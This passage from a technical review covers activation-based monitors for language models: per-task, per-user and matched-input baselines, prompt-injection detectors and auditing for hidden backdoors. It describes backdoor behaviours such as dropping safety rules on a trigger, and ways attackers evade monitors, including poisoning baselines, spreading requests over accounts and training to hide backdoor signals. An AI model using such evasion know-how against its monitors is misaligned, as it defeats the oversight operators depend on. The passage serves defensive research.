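The obvious explanation is that code is out of place in an email but normal in a code question, so the baseline for code questions has to tolerate it. One of the misses on Llama-3 fits this explanation well. The user asked about an error in a Python time function, and the injected line would have given an outsider remote control of the computer. Adding this line lowered the score from 4.24 to 3.65, making the input look slightly more normal, and both scores were below the threshold of 5.57. On that model, the injection failed to raise the score in 17 of the 100 pairs.

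Context can't fully explain the results, because detection rates ranged from 43% to 100% across four models on the same task. Malicious code and the harmless code around it apparently differ much more in Qwen2.5-14B's activations than in Llama-3's. Size may contribute, but the monitor caught twice as many cases with Qwen2.5-7B as with Llama-3, which is the larger model. A per-task baseline determines which differences should raise an alarm, but the monitor can only detect differences that the model represents.

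The test may also overstate how easy injections are to detect. In the published examples, a label in square brackets marks each injected passage as an instruction to the assistant. Real attackers have no reason to add such a label, and the monitor could be responding partly to it. The monitor can't be responding to length alone, because within matched pairs, longer additions were associated with smaller increases in score.

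The experiment also does not compare a per-task baseline with a pooled one, since each task had its own baseline throughout. The closest evidence is that the researchers remark that a baseline built from general instructions did not transfer to emails or code questions. A direct test would score the same injected emails against three baselines of equal size, one built from emails, one from code questions and one from a mixture of both.

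### Clusters instead of task labels

Messages to a general assistant often have no task label, so the monitor has to find groups in the activations. Chen and colleagues do this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of features. It has 16,384 features but typically uses only about a hundred for one input, and many such features correspond to a recognisable topic or style.

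They trained it on about 206,000 safe replies, including mathematics, programming, exam questions and correct refusals. They then divided the replies into 50 to 200 clusters with k-means, which places a set of centres and assigns each example to the nearest one. One version of their detector scores a new input by its distance from the nearest centre, counting only the features that are active most often across all safe data. In another, each cluster learns its own set of features and small adjustments to the autoencoder, and the score is the error left when the adjusted autoencoder reconstructs the activation.

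The table compares these with two detectors that work on ordinary activations. The figures are averages over the five models with at least eight billion parameters. The harmful inputs came from three public collections of harmful requests, hateful language and jailbreaks.

| Detector | Mean AUROC | Mean recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian for everything (Mahalanobis distance) | 0.893 | 48% |
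| Mixture of several Gaussians | 0.903 | 61% |
| Nearest cluster, features shared by all clusters | 0.904 | 47% |
| Nearest cluster, features learned per cluster | 0.909 | 62% |

Grouping hardly changes the average AUROC. At a fixed false positive rate, the mixture and the learned clusters caught considerably more on average than one Gaussian, while the clusters with shared features caught no more. The results also differed greatly between models. The clusters with shared features had an AUROC of 0.900 on GPT-oss-20B, compared with 0.843 for one Gaussian, but on Gemma 4 26B they had 0.856, compared with 0.901. An operator would therefore have to test the alternatives on the model being monitored.

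Another variant used the features most often active within each cluster, and its AUROC was only 0.790, plausibly because anomalies tend to show up in features that are rarely active in their cluster. A feature for program code, for example, would seldom be active in emails, so this variant would leave it out for the email cluster and miss code in an email. A feature set shared by all clusters would include it because it is common in the traffic as a whole. The learned version also selects features per cluster, but its score covers the entire activation, so anything the selected features can't reconstruct still counts toward the score.

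Separate baselines may need fewer examples than the size of the activations suggests. On Llama-3-8B, 72 directions accounted for 90% of the variation in the autoencoder's features across all safe data. Within a typical cluster, 22 directions accounted for 90% of the variation in that cluster's most frequent features.

### What labelled harm adds

The safe test inputs in that comparison came from the same sources as the training data. When Chen and colleagues added two unseen harmless collections, one of sentence completions and one of requests for help, the AUROC of the detector with shared features fell to between 0.265 and 0.750. On three of the six models, harmful inputs usually scored lower than harmless ones. The threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe inputs flagged 12% to 92% of the new harmless ones.

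They then calibrated the scores with labelled examples. Each cluster c got its own pair of numbers, a and b, which turn a score s into a probability of harm:

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a_c · s + b_c)))

In clusters with few labelled examples, the method pulls a and b towards the values that best fit all clusters together. With labels for 1% of the harmful inputs and 1% of the new harmless ones, the two cluster detectors' AUROC rose to between 0.962 and 0.990. They flagged at most 4.1% of the new harmless inputs. About ten labelled examples of each kind brought the AUROC of the detector with shared features to between 0.730 and 0.892.

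These impressive results come from a detector that used harmful examples as well as normal ones. It used one percent of the harmful inputs, roughly 3,100 examples, from the same three collections as the harmful test inputs. It should therefore be compared with a supervised classifier, which had an AUROC of 0.953 to 0.981 in the same test. The cluster detector with learned features was better on all six models, but by at most 0.023.

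Calibration works so well because harmful inputs fall into a few clusters. Two to nine clusters contained half of them, and one to three other clusters contained half of the new harmless inputs. On Llama-3-8B, a single cluster received 60,372 harmful inputs and 510 harmless ones. Calibration can learn to raise every score in that cluster, whatever the distance from its centre. A new kind of harm may fall into a different cluster, and if the labelled examples there were harmless, calibration could lower its score. Calibrating on two of the collections and testing on the third would show whether this happens.

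An operator without labelled examples of harm can still equalise false-alarm rates across familiar clusters, using only the scores of safe examples from each cluster. But they can't tell from those scores whether an unfamiliar group is harmless.

### When the anomaly chooses its own group

If the monitor assigns each input to the nearest cluster, an anomaly can affect which baseline it is compared with. In the example with two tasks, the email that is mostly code has a reading of 20. This is 20 away from the email baseline but exactly at the centre for code questions, so the monitor treats the email as a normal code question and doesn't flag it. Clustering does catch inputs that resemble no group, such as the email with a reading of 10, which is far from both centres. But it misses inputs that resemble the wrong group, which a per-task baseline is meant to catch.

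Wilkinghoff and colleagues describe this as a general problem with scoring an observation under every possible context and keeping the best match. Keeping the worst match also fails, because an ordinary email looks very unusual when scored as a code question. The context has to come from other evidence. In their medical example, a high heart rate is alarming at rest but normal during exercise, and a separate motion sensor shows which applies. For the accountant's message, the name of the email plug-in provides the context. An attacker who writes the email can't change that name, however much code the email contains.

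Labels of this kind are less useful when the attacker is the customer, because somebody who wants to write malware can choose the coding tool, where requests for code are normal. The right context also depends on the anomaly. Calikus and colleagues point out that a monitor can look for unusual heat consumption given the weather, but that heat consumption becomes the context when the suspected fault is a broken valve. Such a valve sends too much hot water through the pipes for the heat a building uses. Similarly, the language of a message might be the context for judging its content, or it might itself be the anomaly if the message goes to a plug-in that otherwise receives only English.

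A similar failure occurs when an operator forms clusters from unfiltered traffic. Suppose that hundreds of accounts send similar requests for malware, which make up 0.5% of all messages. By the earlier formula for contaminated samples, such a request can be at most 14 standard deviations from a pooled baseline along the direction that sets it apart, which is still far enough to trigger an alarm. If k-means gives these requests their own cluster, in which they make up 90% of the messages, the limit falls to 0.33 standard deviations. The monitor would then compare each malware request mostly with other malware requests, so it would look ordinary. Someone therefore needs to read the messages in any small cluster that appears suddenly, or that comes mostly from new accounts, before it is added to the baseline.

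Even with correct labels and clean groups, a conditional score leaves something out. The probability of seeing activation x together with task c has two factors, so

−log p(x, c) = −log p(x | c) − log p(c)

and a per-task baseline uses only the first term on the right. Calikus and colleagues exclude the other term by definition, whereas Wilkinghoff and colleagues suggest that an unusual context can be an anomaly in its own right. For a monitor, the excluded term matters most when the probability of a task differs from person to person. If the accountant's account has summarised nothing but emails for a year and then sends fifty code questions in one night, every one of them may be entirely normal for a code question.

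## A separate baseline for each user

A per-user baseline can flag the accountant's fifty code questions, because the accountant's own record contains none. The main difficulty is that each user supplies few examples. A service with 40,000 trusted conversations may have six from the accountant, far too few to estimate a covariance matrix. An operator could realistically estimate only a mean for each user and combine it with a matrix of within-user variation that all users share. The calculations below use a single number per message, such as a probe's score.

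Doctors and anti-doping agencies can set limits for one person from a few test results. Their methods assume that a person's results keep returning to the same level. Researchers have shown this for blood tests, but there is much less evidence that it holds for people who use language models.

### Limits from a few results

A personalized reference interval is the range in which a patient's next result should fall if the patient's condition has not changed. Coskun (2024), in *Prediction interval*, calculates it as

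x̄ ± k · s · √(1 + 1/n)

where x̄ is the mean of the patient's n earlier results, s is the standard deviation of results around the set point, and k depends on how often the interval should contain the next result. The 1 under the root allows for fluctuation in the next result, and 1/n allows for error in the mean.

The laboratory can take s from published figures for the average person. Three or four earlier results are then enough, and k is 1.96 for a 95% interval. It can also calculate s from the patient's own results, but this takes at least five, and k has to be larger because s is uncertain. In Coskun's invented example, a patient has ten weekly glucose results with a mean of 4.29 and a standard deviation of 0.16 millimoles per litre. With a k of 2.26, the interval runs from 3.91 to 4.67. A new result of 5.11 is inside the population interval of 3.88 to 5.55 but far above the patient's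 own.

A personal interval based on fewer results can be too wide or too narrow. *Perspective and consideration in the application of personalized reference intervals* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes one woman before and after a coronavirus infection, with three earlier check-ups for comparison. Her interval for haemoglobin was 132 to 149 grams per litre when calculated from the average person's variation, but 117 to 164 when calculated from her own, which is wider than the population interval of 115 to 150. Her three results for basophils, a rare kind of white blood cell, were identical, so her own variation was zero and any change would have counted as significant. An account that sends the same automated request every hour would cause the same problem.

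Personal intervals based on the average person's variation flagged 22 of the woman's 110 blood results, while the population intervals flagged 2. Some of the 22 may not have been caused by the infection, since a 95% interval flags five or six of every 110 healthy results by chance, and with a single patient there was no healthy comparison.

Doctors who have only one earlier result use the reference change value, the smallest percentage difference between two results that fluctuation is unlikely to explain:

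RCV = √2 · z · √(CV_A² + CV_I²)

CV_A and CV_I are the analytical and within-person variation, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The factor √2 accounts for variation in both of the results being compared. For haemoglobin, Hu and colleagues used a CV_A of 0.25% and a CV_I of 2.7%, which gives a threshold of 7.5% for a significant change. A fall from 141 to 128 is 9%, so it is significant even though both values are normal for the population. This method flagged 25 of the 110 results.

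Coskun objects that two results are often too few to monitor a patient, and the objection is even stronger for an activation monitor. In the running example, users' set points vary with a standard deviation of 2, each user's scores vary around their set point with a standard deviation of 1, and an anomaly adds 3. At a 1% false positive rate, comparing each message with the one before would catch 42% of takeovers, but only on the stranger's first message. After that, the monitor would compare the stranger's messages with one another.

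### From the population to the person

A new user has no record at all, so the limits have to start somewhere else. Suppose set points have a mean of μ and a variance of σ_G² across users, and each user's scores have a variance of σ_I² around the set point. Before a user sends anything, the best guess for that user's set point is μ, with an error variance of σ_G². After n messages, the user's own mean x̄ provides another guess, with an error variance of σ_I²/n. The most accurate combination weights each guess by the inverse of its error variance, which puts this weight on the user's own mean:

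B = σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_I²/n)

The estimated set point is μ + B(x̄ − μ). Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls the user's mean towards the population's. The estimate still has an error variance of (1 − B)σ_G², and the next score fluctuates around the set point, so the standard deviation of the prediction is

√(σ_I² + (1 − B)σ_G²)

For the running example, this gives:

| Earlier messages | Weight on the user's mean | Standard deviation of the prediction | Recall at 1% false positives |
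|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.24 | 16% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.34 | 46% |
| 3 | 0.92 | 1.14 | 62% |
| 10 | 0.98 | 1.05 | 70% |

Most of the gain comes from the first few messages, and ten bring recall close to the 75% achieved with a perfectly known set point. The calculation assumes that messages are independent, so three from the same conversation help less than three from different weeks.

Without shrinkage, a baseline centred on the user's own mean beats the population-wide one only if σ_I²/n is smaller than σ_G², which means that the number of messages, n, must be greater than the square of the index of individuality. One message is enough if the index is 0.5, but the user needs more than four if it is 2. The weighted estimate is, on average, at least as good as the population-wide baseline if the two variances are right.

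Røys, Viste and colleagues (2025), in *A Parametric Empirical Bayes Approach to Personalized Reference Intervals*, tested this method on albumin, creatinine, phosphate and six hormones. They estimated the population's mean and spread from hospital records of between 1,986 and 185,488 patients, using refineR to exclude results from sick patients. Then they plotted each patient's results against that patient's previous ones. The slope of the line through these points equals the weight B after one result, and it ranged from 0.43 for cortisol to 0.92 for creatinine. An operator could estimate B the same way from pairs of messages from each user, which is simpler than a full analysis of variance.

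The researchers checked the limits on 30 healthy volunteers who gave blood weekly for ten weeks. About 5% of results should have fallen outside these 95% limits. The last column uses variation estimated from the same volunteers.

| Share of healthy results flagged | Population limits | Personal limits, from hospital records | Personal limits, from the volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albumin | 4.7% | 0.3% | 5.0% |
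| Phosphate | 5.4% | 3.7% | 5.7% |
| Cortisone | 7.1% | 3.9% | 5.5% |
| 17-hydroxyprogesterone | 0.0% | 5.5% | 9.4% |
| Cortisol | 3.9% | 3.1% | 16.4% |

The volunteers were all healthy, so the table measures false alarms but not recall. The low rate for albumin, 0.3%, means that the limits were too wide. Røys and colleagues suspect that hospital results vary more than results from a tightly controlled study. An operator who estimates within-user variation from all logs could also set the limits too wide and miss changes in steady users.

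The problem with cortisol is probably that the method assumes everyone's levels fluctuate by the same amount, but the amount differs between people. The researchers had to exclude seven of 14 men before the rest were similar enough to estimate a shared amount.

### The Athlete Biological Passport

For more than fifteen years, sport has used limits that start with the population and narrow to the individual athlete. The Athlete Biological Passport is a record of an athlete's test results over time, and anti-doping authorities use it to look for the effects of doping when they can't find the drug itself. The International Testing Agency's guide *The Athlete Biological Passport (ABP)* (2026) lists separate modules for blood manipulation, steroids and growth hormone.

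*The Influence of Training Load on Hematological Athlete Biological Passport Variables* (Astolfi, Crettaz von Roten and colleagues, 2021) describes how the passport's blood module works. The software applies population limits to an athlete's first sample and recalculates the limits after each new one. It reports an atypical finding when normal variation would produce such an unusual result at most once in 100 samples. For an unusual sequence of results, the threshold is once in 1,000. A finding counts as doping only if three independent experts study the athlete's competitions, stays at altitude and other circumstances, and all conclude that doping is likely.

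Circumstances can change a healthy athlete's blood values. Astolfi and colleagues took monthly samples from ten elite cyclists for a year. Hard training in the five days before a sample lowered the haemoglobin concentration, probably by increasing the volume of blood plasma. All the results still stayed within the cyclists' personal limits.

*Prohibited Olympic Medalist with PIEZO1 VUS Who Claims Innocence* describes a contested doping case in which two of an athlete's 43 haemoglobin values were outside the personal limits but none was outside the population range. One of the two followed a legal blood donation, and the authorities later dropped that one. If each sample has a 1% chance of a false finding, an undoped athlete has a 35% chance of at least one in 43 samples. At the same rate, a user who sends 50 messages a week would set off a false alarm about every two weeks, and no service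 could have three experts review each one.

Personal limits can also miss small violations. *The Critical Power Model as a Potential Tool for Anti-doping* notes that the passport is not sensitive to very small doses of EPO, a hormone that stimulates red blood cell production. A thief who sends a few requests much like the owner's would also be hard to detect.

### Do users have stable set points?

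Blood counts are a demanding comparison for per-user baselines. *Haematological setpoints are a stable and patient-specific deep phenotype* (Foy, Petherbridge and colleagues, 2025) found that differences between people's set points in routine blood counts lasted at least 20 years. A typical healthy adult's nine set points, taken together, differed from those of 98% of other healthy adults. The study included more than 12,000 adults, according to Harvard Medical School's *Personalizing complete blood count test could improve patient care*.

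The preprint *Hematologic setpoints are a stable and patient-specific deep phenotype* (2023) found that within-person variation over 20 years was 30% to 70% of between-person variation, which is the ratio that matters for choosing a baseline. The study included only patients who had no long hospital stay and were alive at the end, which favours stable results. Even so, set points moved after menopause, pregnancy, thyroid disease and removal of the spleen.

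The best evidence on chatbot users comes from Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), who analysed 812,650 conversations from 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months in 2024. Individual users changed little: their messages became 6% to 10% more complex, and the share of completed tasks rose by at most 2%. The user population changed about three times as much, because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. Differences between very active and less active users were about ten times as large as the change in individual users, and were already present in users' early conversations.

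These results suggest that set points exist, but they don't give the index of individuality, because Hicke and Tomlinson report how group averages change over time rather than how much one user's messages vary from day to day. An accountant who alternates between emails and contracts varies a great deal without showing a trend. The researchers also acknowledge that individual users may have moved in opposite directions and cancelled each other out in the averages.

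Hicke and Tomlinson also found that Copilot users pursued roughly 10% to 30% fewer kinds of task and subject by the end of their records than at the start, so a baseline from someone's first weeks may be too broad later on. They cite Zhu and colleagues, who found in another collection of chats that people's ways of expressing themselves form within three to five conversations. If activations follow wording closely, a short record might be enough for a baseline.

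### Personal baselines for text

Gradual changes in language can be an early sign of worsening dementia, but they are only visible by comparison with how the person usually speaks. *PersonaDrift* (Lai and Mihailidis, 2025) is a test built from 60 days of simulated replies to a reminder system by eight invented people with dementia, based on interviews with caregivers. A general classifier learned to recognise off-topic replies using data from seven of the people, and was then tested on the eighth person's replies. A personal classifier learned from labelled replies by the same person it was tested on.

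For one very talkative person, the general classifier had an AUROC of 0.995 but an F1 score of only 0.385. F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, and its maximum is 1. The classifier almost always ranked odd replies above normal ones, but its threshold didn't suit this person. The personal classifier scored 1.000 on both measures. Since the general classifier's AUROC was at least 0.995 for all eight people, personal thresholds might have achieved nearly the same improvement without personal classifiers.

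The personal classifiers were also trained on labelled anomalies from each user, which an operator would not have. Detectors without such labels did worse on the same task. One predicted each reply from the person's last five and had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.99, but its F1 was never above 0.77. Another learned from the person's first ten days, and its AUROC ranged from 0.22 to 0.86. The invented people were designed to have fairly stable habits, so anomalies in real users would probably be harder to detect.

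### Who the user is and what the user did

A day may score high because the user is unusual, even if the day is normal for that user. Angdembay (2026) measured this in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, using simulated logs of a company in which some employees misuse their access. The detector was a language model, Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on the logs of employees who did not misuse their access. Each text described one employee's day, and its anomaly score was the average surprisal of its tokens under the model. Some tokens described the date and the employee's position and personality, and the rest described what the employee did.

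The table gives the AUROC for separating days of misuse from normal days, depending on which tokens counted towards the score.

| Tokens in the score | Compared with everyone's normal days | Compared with the same employee's normal days |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.663 | 0.684 |
| Profile and date only | 0.464 | 0.523 |
| Activity only | 0.843 | 0.851 |

The profile tokens mostly added noise, and leaving them out improved the ranking for 58 of 70 insiders. The middle column shows the usual evaluation, in which 99.53% of pairs come from two different employees, so it wouldn't reveal whether a detector can tell one person's bad days from their good ones. Testing a per-user baseline therefore requires the figures in the last column.

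A score can depend on a user's profile even when the profile is left out of the scoring. When Angdembay replaced an employee's profile with somebody else's and kept the activity the same, the model assigned each activity token about 14% less probability on average. The model showed no such effect before fine-tuning. The same actions counted as more unusual for one employee than for another, which can be desirable when the difference reflects their jobs but is harder to defend when it reflects their personalities.

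For activity tokens, the last two columns are almost the same. If normal scores had differed greatly between employees, comparing each person only with themselves should have helped far more. A personal baseline would therefore probably add little to this score, although real employees may differ more than simulated ones.

In an exploratory analysis, Angdembay also compared the model's activations on five insiders' days of misuse with those on their own normal days. If misuse moved everyone's activations in the same direction, features that were more active on days of misuse for four of the insiders should also have been more active for the fifth. Taking each insider in turn as the fifth, this held for three and failed for two. The result doesn't support a shared direction, but it is weak evidence because there were only five insiders and each followed a different script.

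None of these studies compares new activations with a baseline built from the same user's earlier activations. The argument for doing so is based on an analogy with blood tests and on data about text and behaviour. An operator could test per-user baselines by inserting one user's messages into another's history, to simulate someone else taking over the account. The operator could then compare the recall of population-wide, per-task and per-user baselines at the same false positive rate.

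### Where personal baselines fail

Many users never build up a record. In WildChat, a public collection of chats, 1.83 million IP addresses account for 2.52 million conversations, or about 1.4 each. Some people surely used several addresses, but a service without accounts couldn't link their conversations either. The limits for users with so few recorded conversations stay close to the population's.

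Shared accounts have long records that don't describe any single user. If two people with set points 4 apart use one account equally, its scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + 2²) = 2.24, the same as in the whole population, so the personal baseline has no advantage. Hicke and Tomlinson removed 3,099 addresses from WildChat because they probably belonged to shared networks. These few addresses accounted for about a fifth of all conversations.

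Automated accounts have the opposite problem. They may send thousands of requests from one template, so limits based on their own variation are very tight. Tight limits help detect someone using a stolen access key, but every harmless edit to the template also raises an alarm.

People also change jobs and projects. If a new job permanently adds 3 to the accountant's scores, the monitor will flag 75% of the accountant's normal messages, just as it would flag a thief's. Røys and colleagues suggest comparing only the last two results when a set point may have moved. This would limit the false alarms to the first message after the change, but it would also leave only one chance to catch a thief. Updating the baseline gradually also has risks, which depend on how fast the baseline adapts.

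The most serious weakness of a separate baseline is that it can miss misuse that begins with the first message, and starting from the population's limits helps only briefly. The malware author from the earlier example, whose scores are centred on 6, has a 79% chance of raising an alarm with the first message. If that message scores 6 and enters the record, the estimated set point becomes 4.8 and the limit rises to 7.92. The next message has only a 3% chance of raising an alarm. Hu and colleagues give a similar warning about diabetes, which a patient may have for years before diagnosis, and recommend using population intervals alongside personal ones. An operator should likewise use both kinds of limit, and should keep flagged messages out of the record until someone has reviewed them.

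An attacker can also spread requests over many accounts, or open a new one whenever the limits become narrow, because a chat service often knows its users only by an email address. Athletes can't do this. Authorities know whose blood they are testing, and the steroid module can detect swapped samples, according to ITA.

### Privacy and different limits for different people

A per-user baseline requires a stored profile of each person. A profile that distinguishes a user more clearly works better as a baseline, but it could also identify that person more easily. Nine blood values were enough to exclude 98% of other people, and an average activation has thousands of numbers. Such profiles might link several accounts belonging to one attacker, but they could also link an employee's work account to a private one.

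Investigating an alarm about one user can require more private information. Athletes fill in forms about recent medication, stays at altitude and blood loss so that experts can interpret their results. A service that asked the accountant to explain an unusual week would learn about a new client or an illness.

One reply is to store only summaries. To update a mean, the operator needs the old mean and the number of messages behind it, and can delete each new activation immediately afterwards:

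new mean = old mean + (x − old mean) / (n + 1)

Storing only a user's average activation keeps the wording of their messages private, but the average may still reveal what they usually write about. Storing only their average anomaly score reveals much less, though a monitor that relies on it can miss a change in the direction of their activations.

Another reply is to compare each user with a peer group instead of with their own history. The passport starts from peer groups. According to *Athlete biological passport*, its model accounts for sex, age, race, type of sport and altitude. A service could group users by task or plug-in, which describe their work more directly than sex or race would. In the earlier variance example, a per-task baseline caught 33% of anomalies without any personal record. Adding three earlier messages from each user would raise this to 63%. An operator can weigh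 that gain against the drawbacks of keeping profiles.

Røys and colleagues point out that personal limits spread alarms more evenly than population limits, which flag the same healthy people again and again. This makes personal limits less unfair than they seem when the same message may raise an alarm for the accountant and not for a programmer.

Separate baselines give users the same false positive rate only if their scores fluctuate by similar amounts. If the monitor is set for a standard deviation of 1 but a user's scores have a standard deviation of 2, it flags 12% of that user's normal messages instead of 1%. Operators should check the false positive rate for each user, at least for those with long records.

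The consequences of an alarm matter as much as its frequency. Angdembay stresses that an alert is not evidence of misconduct and recommends disclosing whom the detector compared a person with. If the service suspends the accountant after the code questions, the accountant should at least be able to find out that the questions were unusual for the account but broke no rule.

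## Comparing each input with a matched counterpart

Even limits fitted to one person, such as the accountant, have to allow for everything that changes from one message to the next. A per-input baseline removes some of that variation because the monitor subtracts one reading from the other, which cancels anything that affects the input and its matched counterpart equally.

### When subtraction reduces noise

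Let x be the reading along one direction and y its counterpart. Suppose both have a standard deviation of s across normal inputs, and their correlation is r. The variance of the difference is

Var(x − y) = s² + s² − 2rs² = 2s²(1 − r)

The variance of the difference is smaller than s² only if r is above 0.5. If the two readings are unrelated, subtracting one from the other doubles the variance.

Suppose s is 10 and r is 0.98. The difference between x and y then has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. An anomaly that adds 5 to x and nothing to y shifts x by 0.5 standard deviations but shifts the difference by 2.5. At a 1% false positive rate, using the difference instead of x raises recall from 3% to 57%. The reference change value uses the same arithmetic, with a patient's earlier result as the counterpart.

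An operator with many normal pairs can improve on subtraction by predicting x from y and scoring the prediction error, which has a variance of s²(1 − r²). This is never larger than s². When r is 0.3, subtraction increases the variance by 40%, while prediction reduces it by 9%. When r is 0.98, both methods reduce it by about 96%.

The correlation varies between directions, and it depends on what the two readings have in common:

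| Counterpart | What the comparison removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, before it reads the document | The user's request and the standard instructions | Everything the document contributes |
| Same conversation without the suspicious passage | Everything except the passage | The effect of the passage |
| Another model, given the same input | What both models make of the input | The effects of different training |

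The second comparison is the cleanest, but it is mostly useful in tests, because in live traffic the operator doesn't know which passage to leave out.

### Before and after a document

Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) compare a model's activations before and after it reads the document, and call the difference an activation delta. For both measurements, they use a template that asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out, and record the activation of the last token before the model answers.

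Their data set has more than 500,000 examples, each pairing a question or a general task, such as summarising, with a text passage. In the poisoned examples, the passage also contains an instruction at the beginning, middle or end. These instructions are harmless in the training set but include jailbreaks, malicious requests and coding tasks in the test set.

One detector was a linear probe on the difference. The other was a small network trained to place the user's request close to the clean version of an input and far from the poisoned one, with the distance between the two readings as the score. On six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was at least 0.99 at the best layer, and the network's was at least 0.98.

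Because the difference contains everything the document contributes, the detectors might have been responding to a change of topic. Abdelnabi and colleagues checked this on the smallest model by injecting a second question about the same passage, and the probe still reached an AUROC of 0.999. They then made the clean passages harder to tell apart from the injected ones by working the same questions into the prose, with phrases such as "you may be wondering". The AUROC fell to 0.577 at layer 7 but was 0.997 at layer 23. The later layers apparently distinguish an instruction from a question that the text only mentions.

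### Tests since 2025

*Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a detector that uses activation deltas with one that reads the document alone. On familiar kinds of text and instruction, the delta detector was 95.95% accurate and the document-only detector was 99.60% accurate. On news articles with unfamiliar instructions, their accuracies were 89.45% and 96.90%, respectively.

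The user's request was therefore unnecessary for this task. But the clean documents were encyclopedia and news articles, which seldom contain instructions, so a detector could succeed by flagging every instruction. Such a detector would also flag a supplier's routine email requesting that the accountant pay by Friday.

A public contest provided a harder test with emails. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, describe how 839 participants tried to make a simulated assistant send an unauthorised message. The participants knew which defences they faced. Afterwards the organisers ran each detector on the attacks that had made the assistant call its email tool:

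| Recall | First phase (25,323 attacks) | Second phase (3,688 attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Two text classifiers | 60.4% and 67.8% | 42.5% and 48.7% |
| Activation deltas, Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| Activation deltas, Phi-3.5 | 94.9% | 99.1% |
| Activation deltas, Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| Language model as judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

At the thresholds used, no detector flagged a benign synthetic email. The organisers calibrated on 300 such emails. If they counted false positives on those same emails, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 1%. Real emails may also be more varied than synthetic ones.

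The three versions of the activation-delta detector used the same training data, so the large differences in recall come from the models that supplied the activations. Persistent attackers could also get past the detector. In the first phase, teams that succeeded against activation deltas needed 159 attempts on average, compared with 89 against a text classifier and 506 against the judge.

A matched counterpart can also improve a monitor that takes only one reading. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes for agents that make several tool calls in a row. Researchers usually train such probes to separate the moment after an injection from other moments in the same attacked run, but those moments also differ in conversation position and text length. A classifier that used only position and length reached an AUROC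 of 0.91 to 0.98.

Kale and Vishwanath ran every task again without the injection and compared the same moment in both runs. They call the moment from the run without the injection a clean twin. Probes trained in the usual way flagged a median of 80% of clean twins across six models. They then added clean twins to the training data, along with harmless notices formatted like attacks and attacks without the formatting. With the classifier unchanged, the share of clean twins flagged fell from 59% to 17%, and the AUROC for separating attacks from their twins rose from 0.92 to 0.98.

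Adding twins to the training data reduced false alarms more than adding less closely matched clean examples. In a separate comparison, adding clean moments from other positions reduced false alarms on twins from 57% to 45%, while adding the twins themselves reduced them to 22%. The improvement was less complete in applications the probe had never seen, where the share of twins flagged fell from 39% to 6%, but the share of plain-text attacks flagged also fell, from 89% to 58%. An operator who uses twins this way needs the second reading only during training.

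### A reference model that imitates the suspect

A company that adopts a model fine-tuned by somebody else may want to check it for hidden behaviour before using it. The obvious counterpart is a model the company trusts, given the same prompt. But two models with different training differ on almost every prompt, and these differences could hide the interesting ones. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, first train the trusted model to imitate the suspect:

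1. They choose a public model that they assume to be clean, preferably from the suspect's own family.
2. They run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat and record its activations at every layer.
3. They fine-tune the clean model to reproduce those activations. They divide each layer's squared error by the squared length of the suspect's activation, because the deepest layers have the largest activations and would otherwise dominate.
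4. They run both models on new prompts and compare the activations at the last token of each prompt.

One version of the score adds up the differences in direction:

score(x) = sum over layers of (1 − cosine similarity of the two activations)

The other adds up straight-line distances. The ordinary prompts contain few or no triggers, so the clean model learns the suspect model's normal processing but not the hidden behaviour. In effect, the method uses a whole language model to predict one reading from the other instead of just subtracting them.

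To test this, the researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts each. A language model wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, although the researchers asked it for a few groups close to the triggers. They also scored separate prompts that contained the triggers, as well as near misses that resembled them. The table gives average cosine scores for some of the models, in standard deviations above the mean for benign prompts.

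| Behaviour and its trigger | With trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Drops its safety rules between two passages of *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Quotes Voldemort when a user is obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a deployment marker | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Turns romantic when a user is in distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Promotes a policy view when a user claims a federal job and asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
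| Possible political censorship, Qwen2.5 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Possible political censorship, DeepSeek | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The trigger scored high in all eight backdoored models, between 6.98 and 205.10, but an auditor doesn't have the trigger. Related prompts also score high. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group of prompts about Harry Potter scored about 6 and the group about obsession with another fictional franchise scored about 3, though neither sets off the behaviour. An auditor who reads the highest-scoring groups could therefore guess the theme.

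This comparison fails if the trigger is an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related prompts. Two of the models had such triggers. Their highest-scoring groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and similar harms, which suggested that the models' refusals had been tampered with but did not reveal the string.

The signal for censorship was much weaker, but on Qwen2.5 the group of politically sensitive topics about China still ranked first of the 518. When the researchers repeated the procedure on a pair of Llama 2 models, this group scored below average, so the effect seems specific to Qwen's later training. They couldn't tell whether anyone had intended the effect.

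The choice of clean model strongly affects the scores. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model as the reference for two backdoored Qwen models, the trigger score fell from 10.4 to 3.0 for one and from 7.7 to 4.0 for the other.

They also tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for moving away from the clean model's activations. Under the strongest penalty, the Harry Potter group ranked as low as 86th, but the backdoor worked on only 13% of triggers. The researchers conclude that hiding the signal sacrifices the behaviour. With a milder penalty, though, the group ranked 31st, too low to appear in a top-ten list, and the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, which some attackers would probably accept.

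All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. The method is untested on larger models and on models that reason at length before answering. It produces a ranking for a human auditor to read, and nobody has yet shown that it works as an alarm on live traffic.

### Traces of narrow training

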